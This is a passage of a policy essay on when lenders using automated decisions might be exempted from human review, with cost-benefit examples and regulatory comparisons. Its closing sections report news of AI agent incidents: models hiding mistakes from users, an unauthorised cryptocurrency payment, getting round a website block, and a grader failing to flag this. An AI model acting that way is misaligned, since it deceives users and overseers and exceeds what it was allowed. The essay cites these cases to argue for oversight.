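Consider a lender with a profit of €20 million whose software decides each year whether to demand early repayment of a million loans. It is right 99.99% of the time. The other 100 borrowers lose €50,000 each, and some of them lose their homes. Reviewing every decision would cost €4 million and prevent 60 of the mistakes, or €3 million of harm. (If the dangerous cases were easy to recognise, the lender could review only those. Suppose they aren't.)

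In total, the reviews cost €1 million more than they save. A regulator that looked only at totals would grant the exemption, and 60 people a year would each lose €50,000 so that a profitable company could save €4 million. Averaging the prevented harm over all the borrowers makes it look trivial, at €3 per loan. Under the British test, a cost one-third higher than the benefit would hardly count as grossly disproportionate.

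This example supports the case against exemptions even though the lender can clearly pay. The best reply is to let the lender stop reviewing but make it compensate every victim in full. It would pay €3 million more in compensation and save €4 million on reviewers, so it would gain and, in theory, no borrower would lose. Fruits and colleagues note that the spaceflight law they admire left operators liable for damages. But compensation works only if borrowers discover the mistake, can prove it, and receive the money before they lose their homes. A lender that wants this exemption should have to find its own mistakes and compensate borrowers without waiting for a lawsuit.

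### Services that can't pay for their own safeguards

A stricter view is that a service that can survive only by omitting safeguards isn't viable, just as a restaurant isn't viable if it can't afford to refrigerate its meat. OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that Congress, when it passed the workplace safety law, knew compliance would be expensive and believed that such costs "were part of the cost of doing business".

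The view is too harsh where customers have no better option. The app that advances people €50 for a €2 fee, for example, can't afford a €7 review. If it closes, some users will borrow from a relative, while others will pay a larger overdraft charge or go to an illegal lender. A regulator should find out what users would do instead before it decides the app isn't worth having. It should also check whether an appeal rule, which costs much less than reviewing every advance, would deal with most of the harm.

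Some people would object to an exemption even if every customer gained on average, because they think a human should make certain decisions about people. Public Citizen calls Americans "rights-holders" without claiming that they have a right to human judgement. EU legislators have gone further by letting consumers demand human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess them for credit, with no exception for lenders that find this expensive. The Platform Work Directive allows only a human to close a courier's account.

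If a human hearing is a right, the lender's finances don't matter, just as a court can't skip a trial because the defendant is probably guilty and judges are costly. The best reply is that the right needn't apply to every decision, since most people who get their loan don't want to discuss it. At the hypothetical lender, offering a human hearing on request costs €0.60 per decision, compared with €4 for having a person review every decision. Applicants who prefer a quick automated answer can still get one, or they can ask for a person if, for example, their application doesn't explain six months of parental leave.

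### How an exemption makes compliance unaffordable

Viability also depends on what a company's rivals have to do. Suppose two lenders each spend €0.84 per decision on human oversight and earn a profit of €0.50 after that. If a regulator exempts one of them, that lender can cut its price by €0.60 per decision and still earn €0.74. If the other lender matches the price, it loses €0.10 on every decision. It can then truthfully tell the regulator that human oversight has made its business unviable, even though the rule is the same as when it was profitable.

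HSE's insistence on a level playing field makes sense for this reason. If a rule binds every lender, they can all raise their prices a little without losing customers to a rival that skipped the work. OSHA likewise asks whether a whole industry can absorb a cost. EPIC complains that relief rewards companies for taking shortcuts, which is the same problem from the position of a company that complied.

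Regulators usually offer the same relief to everyone who meets the conditions, as the US trucking regulator did with warning lights. This is fair to competitors, but it extends any increase in risk from one company's customers to the whole market. Evidence from a trial with a few thousand users may not be enough to justify that. A regulator that grants a waiver to one lender should therefore assume that others will soon want it too, and ask for evidence good enough to justify waivers for all of them.

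### A cheap reviewer who makes things worse

In both earlier thought experiments, the reviewers did some good. A different reviewer might, like the worst one in the break-even example, spoil slightly more decisions than she corrects, but work so fast that each review costs only ten cents. The lender could easily afford her, but its customers would be better off without her reviews.

The example supports relief from this kind of review equally for rich and poor companies, so commercial viability is irrelevant. HSE's guidance contains the same principle. If a safety measure creates greater risks than it removes, even after the employer has controlled both properly, the employer should not introduce it. For example, putting up protection against falling objects could endanger the scaffolders more than it helps people in the street.

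Under the condition about proper control, the lender should find out whether the reviewer would do better with more time and a full file before it drops her. Article 14 doesn't protect her present job, because it requires oversight to be effective, and hers isn't. The lender may need a different method of oversight rather than an exemption.

If every method fails, the law has no obvious answer. Gaube and colleagues say researchers still have to settle what happens when effective human oversight is "impossible or infeasible." A regulator could accept a different safeguard, such as independent testing with compensation for errors. It could also prohibit that use of the system, which is the better choice if the system makes worse decisions than the people it would replace.

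### "Humans must always retain control"

Several governments took positions on human control of AI in 2026 that might seem to apply to loan officers. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls this a "core principle" for an agreement that Britain wants to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

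Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, so the principle doesn't necessarily rule out exemptions from human oversight, though a literal reading might. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The statement doesn't mention lending or hiring, and since February 2026 British law has let companies automate most important decisions about people, as long as they provide safeguards such as human intervention on request.

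Donald Trump took the opposite position at the United Nations in September, saying that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed an initiative led by Norway and Finland to draw up global rules. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That gives an agency little guidance on whether to grant a waiver, and his own administration's trucking regulator still had to apply a safety test before it approved the lights.

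Incidents involving AI agents give a more practical reason for caution. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* describes models that hid mistakes from users and uploaded files to the internet to create citations. By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată în criptomonede*. In one, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. In another, an agent downloaded hospital-bed data from a government website after the site blocked its request.

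These incidents have little bearing on ordinary credit scoring or medical imaging, since a scoring model that produces a number can't search for a wallet. OpenAI also warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so nobody can use them to estimate an error rate for the break-even rule. The incidents matter more for companies that give agents access to bank accounts, patient records or the internet. Such a company should limit what the agent can reach, record what it does and have people ready to stop it. Approving each final answer would not be enough, because the answer may look fine even when the agent broke into a system to get it.

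Slow detection is a more general problem. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI classed two of the incidents it disclosed in October as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred. The hypothetical lender makes 250,000 decisions in three months. If a new fault affected 1% of them and went unnoticed for that long, 2,500 people would receive a wrong decision. The AI that graded the hospital-bed task also did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on software alone to find such faults.

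Some of the models in Global News's account hid mistakes from users, which is the least dramatic behaviour it describes but the most relevant to lending. If an agent preparing a loan application misread the applicant's income and hid the mistake, a credit officer who saw only the agent's summary would have no reason to doubt the figure. To catch the error, she would need the payslips and enough time to read them.
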